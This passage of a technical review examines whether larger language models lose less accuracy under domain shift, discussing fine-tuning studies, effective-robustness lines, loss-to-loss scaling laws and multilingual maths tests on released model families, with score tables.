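| Questions | RoBERTa Large | 355M | 82.01 | 81.72 | 0.29 | 2.53 |
| Questions | DeBERTa XS | 70M | 73.41 | 72.36 | 1.06 | 5.16 |
| Questions | DeBERTa Small | 142M | 71.83 | 71.19 | 0.64 | 6.19 |
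| Questions | DeBERTa Base | 184M | 78.56 | 78.37 | 0.19 | 3.55 |
| Questions | DeBERTa Large | 435M | 74.54 | 74.10 | 0.44 | 2.72 |

The best evidence for an effect of size comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa Large scored 3.5 points higher than RoBERTa Base in familiar genres and 4.7 points higher in unfamiliar ones, and its largest drop on any target domain was also much smaller.

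In sentiment analysis, the larger model reduced the average drop by only half a point. Calderon and colleagues achieved as much with a small change to fine-tuning. Keeping RoBERTa Base's token embeddings (the numerical vectors that represent each word or piece of a word) fixed reduced its average drop from 3.46 to 2.96 points and its worst target drop from 19.18 to 12.99. The larger model did not improve on the worst target drop. In natural language inference, fixing the embeddings reduced the average drop to 2.27 points, a much smaller improvement than the larger model's.

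The question-answering results show a less clear pattern. The domains are subject categories of Wikipedia articles, such as history and science, and the average drops are around a point or less at every model size. DeBERTa Large scored four points lower than DeBERTa Base on familiar subjects, even though Calderon and colleagues had tuned both. Something other than size probably went wrong for the large model, so its drop is weak evidence about the effect of size.

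In a second version of the question-answering data, the share of unanswerable questions varied between domains. DeBERTa Large now had the best ID score of the four sizes, 79.82, and the largest average drop, 0.77 points. DeBERTa Small scored 0.90 points higher outside its source domain than inside it. The four sizes ranked differently on both measures than in the first version, although the task and the source articles were the same.

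Average ID and OOD scores usually settled within a few epochs (passes through the training data), but the lowest cross-domain score kept fluctuating. A model's worst drop can therefore depend on which epoch training stopped at.

Calderon and colleagues also tested size in few-shot prompting. They put four demonstrations from one domain in the prompt and tested models on three domains per task, with 200 test examples from each. The average drop in sentiment analysis fell from 1.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter version of Orca 2 to 0.3 with the 13-billion-parameter version, and the drop in question answering fell from 2.2 to 0.4. The drop rose from 0.3 to 1.3 in inference and from 2.1 to 3.4 in aspect-based sentiment analysis, which concerns opinions about particular features of a product or service.

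The Orca models compared in question answering were very unequal even in familiar domains, where the smaller one scored 25.8 and the larger one 62.8. Calderon and colleagues also compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They had to compress all three to fit the largest into memory, and the largest model's scores fell sharply in two tasks. Drops appeared to shrink with size overall, but they described the Llama 2 results as inconclusive.

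### Search in unfamiliar domains

Search engines provide a useful test because developers often train a model on one large collection of queries and then use it on others. Many systems first pick candidate documents with a keyword formula called BM25, then sort them with a reranker. The reranker is a language model that takes a query and a document together and scores how well they match.

*No Parameter Left Behind* (Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2022) compares three sizes of the reranker monoT5, all fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a collection of passages from the search engine Bing. It tests them on new domains using the 18 datasets of the BEIR benchmark, which include financial, biomedical and news texts.

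| Model | Parameters | MS MARCO (MRR@10) | Average of 18 new datasets (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 0.187 | 0.433 |
| MiniLM reranker | 22M | 0.390 | 0.489 |
| monoT5 | 60M | 0.357 | 0.426 |
| monoT5 | 220M | 0.381 | 0.478 |
| monoT5 | 3B | 0.398 | 0.532 |
| GTR | 4.8B | 0.388 | 0.458 |

The two columns use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much performance dropped. MRR@10 averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten. nDCG@10 counts every relevant document in the top ten, with more weight for higher positions. Going from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised MRR@10 by 4% and nDCG@10 by 11%. The smallest monoT5 scored almost twice as high as BM25 on MS MARCO but slightly lower than BM25 on the new datasets.

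The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 220-million-parameter model on all 18 new datasets, by 0.017 to 0.186. About a fifth of the average gain came from one dataset, ArguAna, on which BM25 still outperformed both models. Because the larger model did better on every dataset, the result is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them. It could still come from a lucky training run, because all 18 comparisons use the same two fine-tuned models, and one good run could improve many of the scores together.

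Factors other than size mattered here too. MiniLM, a distilled reranker with a tenth as many parameters as the middle monoT5, outscored it in both columns. GTR has more parameters than the largest monoT5 and starts from the same pretrained model, T5, but it did worse on the new datasets. GTR is a dense retriever. It converts queries and documents into vectors separately and compares the vectors, which makes search fast. Rosa and colleagues suspected that GTR benefits less from size because its vectors have 768 numbers at every model size.

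Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, studied that kind of model at about twenty sizes. They fine-tuned BERT models with 0.5 to 82 million parameters on MS MARCO for exactly 10,000 steps each and tested them on BEIR. They measured a loss that is low when a model scores a relevant passage well above 256 randomly chosen ones, and fitted it with

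L(N) = (M/N)^μ + δ

where N is the number of parameters outside the token embeddings, M and μ are constants, and δ is the loss that remains at any size. The loss on new domains fell smoothly as models grew, but more slowly than the loss on MS MARCO.

A later fit that includes both model size and the amount of training data gives a model-size exponent μ of 0.38 for MS MARCO and 0.10 for robustness. With unlimited training data, increasing model size from 0.5 to 82 million parameters would remove 86% of the size-dependent loss on MS MARCO but only 40% under shift. This comparison is rough because the 40% figure averages domain shift with adversarial attacks.

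Some of the OOD loss may come from the test data rather than the model. In a parallel experiment on Chinese search data, the fitted δ was 0.07 for familiar data and 0.96 for new domains. Liu and colleagues suggested that inconsistent labelling in the new datasets could be one reason for such differences.

Rosa and colleagues found that size helped models more in new domains than in the domain they were fine-tuned on, and Liu and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that they used different measures. On MS MARCO, MiniLM scores 0.390 with 22 million parameters and monoT5 scores 0.398 with 3 billion, so the ranking score may leave little room for larger models to show an advantage, while the loss that Liu and colleagues measured could keep improving.

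The designs differ as well. Liu and colleagues used vectors of 768 numbers for all models, the same restriction that Rosa and colleagues blamed for GTR's slow improvement. The largest model Liu and colleagues tested was also smaller than the middle monoT5. They found that OOD performance depended more on the amount of labelled data than on model size. On a limited budget, labelling more queries may improve robustness more than using a larger dense retriever.

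### Models with billions of parameters

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, extended the comparison to much larger models. They fine-tuned fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters to predict each participant's next choice in transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. They tested robustness to domain shift on 18 experiments from a later collection.

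Oh and Gobet used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The number added depends on a setting called the rank. For the comparison under shift, they trained every model for one pass through the data, with rank 16 and the same learning rate. Some models could process only the beginning of long transcripts and lost 25% to 40% of the choices. Oh and Gobet therefore concentrated on eight Qwen3 and Llama 3 models that had the same limit on transcript length and lost 2.5% of the choices.

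On familiar experiments, the losses of these eight models ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537 nats. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the choice a person made, so these values correspond to typical probabilities of about 60% and 58%. On new experiments, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 nats (typical probabilities of about 45% and 36%), and the largest model in each family was clearly the best.

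Most of this advantage existed before fine-tuning. On new experiments, a Qwen3 model with ten times as many parameters had a loss 0.118 nats lower before fine-tuning and 0.104 nats lower afterwards. On familiar experiments, the difference in loss shrank from 0.062 to 0.014 nats. The pattern was the same for Llama 3. Fine-tuning let the small models catch up on familiar experiments, where they had training data, but hardly at all on new ones, so the gap in loss between familiar and new experiments ended up smaller for large models.

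All fourteen fine-tuned models predicted familiar experiments better than the unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did, but only three predicted new experiments better. A developer who expects a strong domain shift may therefore do better with a large unmodified model than with a small fine-tuned one.

On familiar experiments, a higher rank, which adds more weights, could make up for a smaller model. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had a loss of 0.513 at rank 64, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter model's 0.516 at rank 4. Oh and Gobet tested models on the new experiments only at rank 16, so we don't know whether a higher rank would also help small models there.

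*GLARE* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters to turn questions into database queries. All three reached about 95% on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones they scored 30.3%, 35.0% and 34.3%, so accuracy improved from 2 to 9 billion parameters but not from 9 to 27 billion.

A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters reached 40.0%, more than any of the Gemma models. *GLARE* suggests that the mixture of pretraining data may matter as much as fine-tuning, which fits RoBERTa's advantage over BERT Large. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model scored 4.4% on familiar questions and 4.7% on unfamiliar ones, with no drop because it had not learned the task.

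*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters did worse on new Italian medical datasets than a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model received four demonstrations in its prompt and no fine-tuning, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from the effect of the adaptation method.

*RedOne* (2025) varied the training data for models of several sizes, using tasks from social networks. Mixing general data into the fine-tuning set improved results on tasks the models had not trained on, and the improvement was more visible in larger models. The same recipe can therefore suit some model sizes better than others.

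Larger models can also lose more of what they knew before fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, across twelve models fine-tuned on medical data, larger models' scores fell more on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. The correlation between model size and the fall was 0.72. The fall is measured against the same model before fine-tuning, so this result is compatible with larger models having a smaller drop when they perform their new task in another domain.

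### Why the studies disagree

Some shifts are too mild for size to make a difference. Both BERT-era studies used MultiNLI for natural language inference. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on telephone conversations and tested them on letters and face-to-face conversations. Both sizes of BERT scored on average 0.1 points higher on the new genres than on telephone conversations, so there was no drop for a larger model to reduce. Calderon and colleagues trained and tested on five genres in all combinations. RoBERTa Base dropped by 2.63 points, which left room for the larger model to improve.

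A ceiling on ID scores has the opposite effect. When models of all sizes have ID scores of about 95%, as in *GLARE*, any OOD advantage of a larger model reduces its drop by the same amount. All measures of robustness then rank the models in the same order, but the ID scores may be equal because of a limit in the test. If labelling errors or unpredictable human choices prevent any model from scoring higher, a large model that understands the source domain better will have the same ID score as a small one.

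When models have different ID scores, an effect of size can disappear depending on how the loss is measured. In Calderon and colleagues' sentiment task, RoBERTa Large lost half a point less than RoBERTa Base, but the shift multiplied both models' distance from a perfect score by almost the same factor, 1.70 for Large and 1.71 for Base. In the inference task, this ratio was still lower for Large, at 1.14 against 1.18. For Hendrycks and colleagues' film reviews, the ratio rose with model size in both directions of the shift, from 1.5 to 1.8 in one and from 1.5 to 1.6 in the other.

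The studies also differ in how they chose training settings. Hendrycks and colleagues did little tuning, Calderon and colleagues searched for settings separately for each model and source domain, and Oh and Gobet used one learning rate for all models from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. If the settings suit one size poorly, the resulting drop in performance can be mistaken for an effect of size. Separate tuning reduces this risk but does not remove it, as DeBERTa Large's weak result on the Wikipedia questions shows.

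Many of the comparisons include too few sizes to show a trend. With only BERT Base and BERT Large, one unusual result can determine the direction of the apparent trend. Even with the four DeBERTa models, the direction depends on which sizes are compared. On the original Wikipedia questions, the average drop falls from 1.06 to 0.44 points between the smallest and largest models, but rises from 0.19 to 0.44 between Base and Large.

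## Accuracy and loss under shift across large collections of models

Most of the fine-tuning experiments compared two to four model sizes, whereas a collection of hundreds of models gives a more reliable reference. Researchers plot each model as a point, with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical axis, and fit a line through the points. A larger model that scores better in both domains is further up and to the right, but it has effective robustness only if its point is above the line.

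### Further along the line or above it

The method comes from image classification. Of the 204 classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, only a few were more accurate under natural shifts than their accuracy on the original test set predicted, and most of those were trained on unusually large and varied datasets. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a linear relationship between the two accuracies across many architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and lengths of training.

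One explanation for the lines is that trained networks make similar predictions. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) describes a theoretical result that if models' predictions are similar enough, their accuracies on two datasets must lie close to a line unless the shift is very large. A larger model would then leave the line only if it got different examples right, not just more of them.

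Models on the same line can have very different drops in accuracy. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 on the logit scale and the shift lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.6. A model with 60% ID accuracy falls to 45%, one with 80% falls to 69%, and one with 95% falls to 91%. The drop shrinks from 15 points to 4, but none of the models has any effective robustness because all three lie on the line.

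This may explain some of the smaller drops that Calderon and colleagues reported for larger models. If we treat F1 scores as accuracies, a line of slope 1 through RoBERTa Base in their sentiment task predicts an OOD score of 92.71 for RoBERTa Large, only 0.08 points below its actual score. Nearly all of the half-point difference in drops therefore follows from the higher ID score. In natural language inference, the corresponding line predicts 87.21 and RoBERTa Large scored 87.81, so about half of the reduction in its drop remains unexplained. That half could be effective robustness, but a slope of 1.17 would put both models on the line, and two models are too few to determine the slope.

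### Question answering with 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues applied the method to more than 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Their ID dataset was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles in which each answer is a passage from the article. They measured OOD scores on fifteen other datasets, with questions about sources including Amazon reviews, news, medical articles and film plots. They fitted the baseline to models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on all of SQuAD.

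Among these fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score largely determined the average OOD score. Three types of transformer followed the same trend, and so did models trained with methods meant to increase robustness. To isolate size, Awadalla and colleagues plotted average effective robustness against number of parameters for fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, since the pretraining corpus and architecture stay the same within each family. Size and effective robustness did not correlate strongly.

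This is good evidence against a large effect of size, but it does not rule out a small one. An average over fifteen datasets can hide a gain on one and a loss on another. The results also include only one run of each fine-tuned model. As a check, Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large with different seeds and found no substantial difference in its average robustness.

How a model learned the task mattered more than its size. Models that answered from a prompt, with or without demonstrations, lay well above the line for fine-tuned models. The best fine-tuned model beat the best few-shot prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but their OOD scores were similar. The effective robustness of GPT models also fell back towards the baseline as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

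GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, fine-tuned on a few examples, were more robust than smaller models fine-tuned the same way. Awadalla and colleagues could not attribute this to size, because every other model in that group had a different architecture, fewer parameters, or both. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with search results, prompting generally lost its advantage, but two of the largest models, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT, kept theirs. Here too, the models differ in more than size.

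The shape of the trend also varied between datasets. On new Wikipedia questions, models of all kinds scored about as well as on SQuAD, so there was little loss that a larger model could reduce. On SearchQA, models with better SQuAD scores did only slightly better. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 on SQuAD and quickly after that. Comparing a smaller model below that point with a larger one above it would suggest a much stronger benefit of size than comparing two sizes below it.

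### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

A plot of finished models doesn't show how robustness changes during training. Andreassen and colleagues tested image classifiers after every epoch of fine-tuning. Pretrained models rose above the baseline, peaked and then fell back, while models that started from random weights never rose far above it. OOD accuracy improved throughout, but effective robustness fell after the peak because OOD accuracy rose less than the baseline predicts from the gain in ID accuracy.

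Larger pretrained models reached higher peaks of effective robustness during fine-tuning. This was true of both deeper and wider networks when tested on a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By the end of fine-tuning, the advantage over the baseline had vanished on that test set, but some remained on two harder ones, one of objects in unusual positions and one of artistic renderings. More pretraining data and more varied data also raised the peak.

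The effect of size can therefore depend on when fine-tuning stops. The larger model may lie further above the line if fine-tuning stops early, but both models may end up on the line if it continues to convergence. Fine-tuning models of every size for the same number of epochs doesn't remove this dependence, because a large model can then be closer to convergence than a small one.

At their peak, the models also correctly classified about 10% of the examples that every other model in the collection got wrong. This fits the explanation that models fall on a line because they make similar predictions, since these models left the line while making different predictions from the rest. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping high effective robustness at high ID accuracy, and none worked. Their experiments all concern images, but the decline that Awadalla and colleagues found with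 more fine-tuning examples suggests a similar pattern in language models.

### Shifts that do not follow one line

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that common tests of domain shift were too easy. One of their examples is SST-2 and IMDb, the film-review datasets that Hendrycks and colleagues used, which have very similar texts by an automatic measure of meaning. Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called BOSS with five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. They looked for OOD datasets that differed from the ID data and caused a severe loss of performance.

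They then varied in-distribution performance by changing model size, the number of training steps, the number of training examples and the number of parameters that fine-tuning could update. The results fell into three main patterns.

| Pattern | Where it occurred | What happens as the ID score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sentiment, names in text, most toxicity shifts | OOD score rises steadily, but less than the ID score |
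| Bent line | Question answering | OOD score rises slowly, then quickly |
| V shape | Mainly natural language inference | OOD score falls, then rises |

A larger model can therefore have both a larger drop and a higher OOD score, as BERT Large did on several shifts, and still lie exactly on the straight line.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the other two patterns to spurious features. A model may first learn that two sentences with many words in common tend to agree, which improves its ID score but lowers its accuracy on other data. Later it learns more of the actual task. So in the V-shaped case, a medium-sized model may do worse under shift than a smaller one, and a large model better than both. A single straight line fitted to all the points would misestimate the robustness of all three.

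In one toxicity shift, OOD scores fell as ID scores rose, which fits none of the three patterns. Its test set came from an automated attack on texts in the source data. The datasets that Yuan and colleagues used to illustrate the bent line and the V shape also contain questions or sentences that people wrote to make a model fail. These cases are closer to adversarial testing than to ordinary domain shift, so curves this irregular may be less common in shifts such as from film reviews to restaurant reviews.

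The BOSS results include one useful comparison of sizes at nearly equal ID accuracy. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, T5-large scored 90.94 on new Amazon reviews and T5-3B, which is about four times as large, scored 90.63. T5-3B scored 3.7 points higher on DynaSent and 1.0 point higher on tweets, but 1.0 point lower on film reviews. The gain on DynaSent may overstate the effect of size. Yuan and colleagues chose that dataset partly because T5-large did badly on it, so a model not used in the selection could score higher there for that reason alone.

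In natural language inference, T5-3B scored 1.2 points higher than a smaller T5 model on the source data and 9.8 points higher on ANLI, a dataset of adversarial sentence pairs. In question answering, it again scored 1.2 points higher on the source data but 2.7 points lower on SearchQA. The large ANLI gain could come from model size, or from the steep side of the V-shaped relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, where a slightly better in-distribution score goes with a much better out-of-distribution score.

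### A law that relates one loss to another

Accuracy is a coarse measure because it doesn't reflect a rise in the probability a model assigns to the correct answer until the model chooses that answer. More recent studies use the loss, which is computed from the probability that a model assigns to each next token. For a multiple-choice question, they measure the loss on the correct answer, given the question. This loss can fall steadily while accuracy stays at chance.

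Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed a law that relates a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another:

L_y(f) ≈ K · (L_x(f) − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here f is a model with N parameters after training on D tokens from a pretraining corpus. L_x(f) and L_y(f) are its losses on datasets x and y. E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses, which would remain on those datasets even for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text from the same corpus. K sets the scale of the relation, and κ sets its curvature. The relation is called a shifted power law because it is a power law after subtracting the irreducible losses.

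When κ is 1, the relation is a straight line. When κ is above 1, equal reductions in L_x bring smaller and smaller reductions in L_y, and when κ is below 1, they bring larger and larger ones. E_y depends on the pretraining corpus as well as on y, so a model trained only on English prose would have a high loss on computer code at any size.

The law contains a claim about size, which becomes visible from the formula for how losses fall during scaling:

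L_x = E_x + s^β, where s = (A/N)^(α/β) + B/D

A, B, α and β are constants. If the loss on y depends on the same s, with another exponent γ and a constant c, then L_y = E_y + (cs)^γ. Substituting for s gives the shifted power law, with κ = γ/β and K = c^γ. A small model trained on many tokens and a large one trained on few can have the same s, in which case they have the same loss on x and the same loss on y. If more parameters helped especially under shift, N would matter more, relative to D, in L_y than in L_x, and models of different sizes would lie on different curves.

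Staying on one curve does not keep the gap between the losses constant. For κ = 1,

L_y − L_x = (E_y − E_x) + (K − 1)(L_x − E_x)

so improving the model narrows the gap if K is above 1 and widens it if K is below 1. The random-feature model from the theory section behaves in the same way, with errors before and after the shift that are linear in each other.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora. Some corpora contained little or no code, and one was entirely code. They let every run finish its planned learning-rate schedule and used only its final loss. Curves fitted to these models predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with about 20 times the largest compute budget in the fit.

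The curves differed between targets. From general web text to code, κ was above 1, so as models got better at English, they gained less and less on code. For multiple-choice tests, κ was often below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that text resembling such questions is rare in the pretraining corpus and that only larger or longer-trained models learn it. A larger model may gain more on an unusual domain than on common text and still follow the same curve as other models.

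### Training data moves the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used this law to find out which parts of a training setup affect generalization. They changed one part at a time, trained new models from scratch and checked whether the results fell on the old curve. The models used either Llama, a transformer architecture, or Mamba, which processes text through a running internal state instead of a transformer's attention mechanism.

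The study covered more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Each configuration supplied 200 to 800 checkpoints, from several sizes and seeds. The researchers measured each checkpoint's loss on five general text corpora and on nine tests of knowledge and common sense, without fine-tuning.

The last column below gives the area between the original fitted curve and the one after the change, for losses from 0 to 2. Losses are in bits per byte, which allows comparison across tokenizers.

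| What changed | Values compared | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, a version of The Pile | 0.22 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba | 0.02 |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule, weight decay | 0.02 |

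Changing the corpus moved the curve about eleven times as far as changing the model size did. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile changed the curve slightly.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared sizes using nine Llama models with 59 to 416 million parameters and nine Mamba models with 69 to 420 million, which differed in width and number of layers. The sizes span a sevenfold range, and the largest model is about as large as BERT Large or DeBERTa Large. The study also included models from other developers with up to 20 billion parameters. These helped to compare corpora, tokenizers and architectures, but were not part of the controlled comparison of sizes. The researchers considered it unlikely that larger models would behave differently.

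Under this law, a larger model can do better in every domain without being more robust than its ID score predicts. Extra parameters lower its loss on dataset x, and its loss on y falls along the curve. A smaller model that reached the same loss on x through longer training would do just as well on y. If a similar curve held for the company with the film reviews, then once it knew each model's score on film reviews, the parameter count would not help it predict the score on restaurant reviews. The larger model could still be the better purchase, because it may be the only one that reaches the higher score.

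Two features of the design limit how far this applies to domain shift. Without matched pairs of ID and OOD datasets, Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared every combination of text corpora and tests. The shift from web text to exam questions changes the format and task as well as the domain, so their curves from one text corpus to another are closer to domain shift. They also did not test fine-tuning, which moved models to a different line in Awadalla and colleagues' data.

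The 6,000 checkpoints are also far from independent. Checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and data order, so a peculiarity of that run can affect hundreds of points. Most checkpoints also come from the middle of training, before the learning rate has fallen to its final value. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accepted this because they lacked the resources for thousands of full runs, and they expected it to have little effect on the comparison of curves. The 528 completed runs from Brandfonbrener and colleagues avoid both problems, but that study was not designed to isolate the effect of model size.

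### What overlapping curves can hide

Curves that overlap on a plot can still differ by enough to matter. An area of 0.02 between two curves, over an interval of 2 bits per byte, is an average distance of 0.01 bits per byte. On a 50-byte answer, that is half a bit, which makes the whole answer about 1.4 times as probable. Accuracy also depends on the wrong answers, but a difference of this size could change which answer a model chooses on close questions. The drops in the fine-tuning studies often differed between model sizes by only half a point to two points, and curves like these cannot rule out effects that small.

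In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' data, individual pairs of models with equal in-distribution loss can have visibly different losses under shift. A Mamba and a Llama model, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu, both had a loss of 2.90 on that corpus. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, their losses were 5.27 and 5.73. Averaged over five tests, they were 3.88 and 4.04. The two models differ in architecture, but the example gives an idea of how large the gap can be.

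The two sizes of Llama also differed sharply on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The loss was 2.24 with 417 million parameters and 3.52 with 365 million, although the losses on FineWeb-Edu were close, at 2.90 and 2.98. The curve for MMLU may be very steep at this point, or something about these particular models may have caused the jump. One pair of models is not enough to tell which, and a curve for the average over many tests would mostly hide the jump.

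Accuracy does not always improve as loss falls. One of the Mamba models never rose above chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, although its loss there followed the law. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it changed erratically, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. A smooth loss-to-loss curve therefore does not guarantee that a larger model will answer more questions correctly in a new domain.

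The outcome also depended on which text was used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how a description continues, training on C4 and training on another web corpus, RedPajama, gave the same trend when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on program code, C4 appeared clearly better. On a test of conversational questions, switching from C4 to code reversed the order of the two corpora. A comparison of robustness can depend on the choice of ID dataset in the same way, particularly when the models had different training data.

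Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, give more direct evidence against the claim that size makes no difference at equal loss. They trained models of several sizes on simplified datasets until each reached the lowest possible pretraining loss. The models still performed differently on later tasks, so size affected something in these experiments that the loss did not measure. Flatter solutions, in which small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly, transferred better. Real pretraining seldom gets that close to the lowest possible loss, so the effect may be weaker or absent in ordinary language models.

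Work from 2026 supports the general pattern at small sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained two transformer designs with 4 to 134 million parameters and hundreds of hyperparameter settings. When they plotted accuracy against pretraining loss on several tests, both designs followed a common trend. This extends the result from loss to accuracy, but only for tests on which such small models can score above chance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues expect the relation to break when the pretraining data change. In chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) identified settings in which pretraining loss alone did not predict downstream performance, although larger models consistently reached a lower loss.

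In the same experiments, Lourie, Cho and colleagues drew hyperparameters at random and counted how often the result came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 7.9% of settings at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A fixed training recipe that isn't tuned for each size is therefore more likely to handicap the smallest model. If equal ID loss does imply equal performance elsewhere, this handicap worsens both for the small model but keeps it on the same curve relating the two. It can then distort a comparison of how much performance drops under shift at different sizes, while leaving a comparison at equal ID loss largely intact.

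## Robustness tests on released model families

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' controlled comparison of model sizes stopped at 420 million parameters. Researchers who want results for much larger models usually have to test ones that developers have already released. A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer releases under a common name, such as Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Testing released models costs far less than training them, but the developer has already made every training decision, and the models may differ in more than size.

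Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compare model sizes in this way. They alter the questions, the tokens, the answer format or the model's output, so none was designed to measure domain shift. But one includes scores in nine languages, which come closer to measuring it.

### New names and numbers in maths problems

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, took 248 school maths problems in nine languages and made five versions of each with new names and numbers. In a harder variant, they also added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an uncle who brings someone apples every week. These changes are input perturbations, because the problems keep their topic, style and structure. Xu and colleagues tested 18 models without demonstrations, including three families in two or three sizes. The table gives average accuracy over the nine languages, and its last two columns compare the original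 problems with the harder variant.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence too | Drop (points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.9 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 27.6 | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.9 | 37.3 | 32.1 | 16.8 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.3 | 52.6 | 49.4 | 16.9 | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6 | 59.4 | 54.6 | 17.0 | 24% |
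| GPT-OSS 20B | 67.0 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 14.7 | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 73.9 | 70.4 | 8.7 | 11% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that size does not predict robustness, because the drop grew with size for Gemma 3 and shrank for GPT-OSS. Their scores support the GPT-OSS claim better than the Gemma 3 claim. GPT-OSS 120B lost 6 points less than the 20B model, but the drops for the three Gemma 3 models were within 0.2 points of each other, and the relative drop shrank with size. Only the ratio of error rates rose steadily, from 1.33 at 4B to 1.60 at 27B. Gemma 2 is a better example of a larger model losing more.

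The 95% intervals for the harder variant are about ±2 points. They seem to describe how much a score varies from one set of names and numbers to another, since they narrow as the number of versions increases. The difference between the two GPT-OSS models is well outside that range.

A drop on this test can have causes other than unfamiliar wording. New names alone changed the Gemma 3 averages by half a point or less, while new numbers alone lowered them by 11 to 13 points. A model may have seen the original problems and their answers in training, which would inflate its original score. The new numbers may also be harder to calculate with. Xu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, classify the mistakes on problems with new numbers. It marked arithmetic errors in 14.8% of the English answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.0% of those from DeepSeek V3. If the larger models in a family calculate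 better, their scores can drop less on this test even if they handle unfamiliar text no better.

### The same problems in other languages

The unaltered problems allow a comparison closer to a domain shift. All nine language versions contain the same problems with the same answers, but models have probably seen far less text in some languages than in others. Xu and colleagues class English, Chinese, French and Japanese as high-resource languages and Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi as low-resource ones. Going from English to Swahili changes P(X) but not the correct answer, as in a covariate shift, although English and Swahili differ much more than film and restaurant reviews do. The shift is assumed because outsiders cannot inspect most of these models' pretraining data.

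| Model | English | Chinese, French, Japanese | Five low-resource languages | Drop from English to low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.9 | 77.7 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.3 | 81.6 | 44.5 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5 | 75.1 | 25.8 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.7 | 86.0 | 49.1 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 87.4 | 57.4 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.6 | 87.4 | 49.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 90.4 | 68.8 | 27.6 |
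| Qwen 3 32B | 89.1 | 89.4 | 34.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.4 | 89.5 | 71.0 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.2 | 71.5 | 31.3 | 63.9 |

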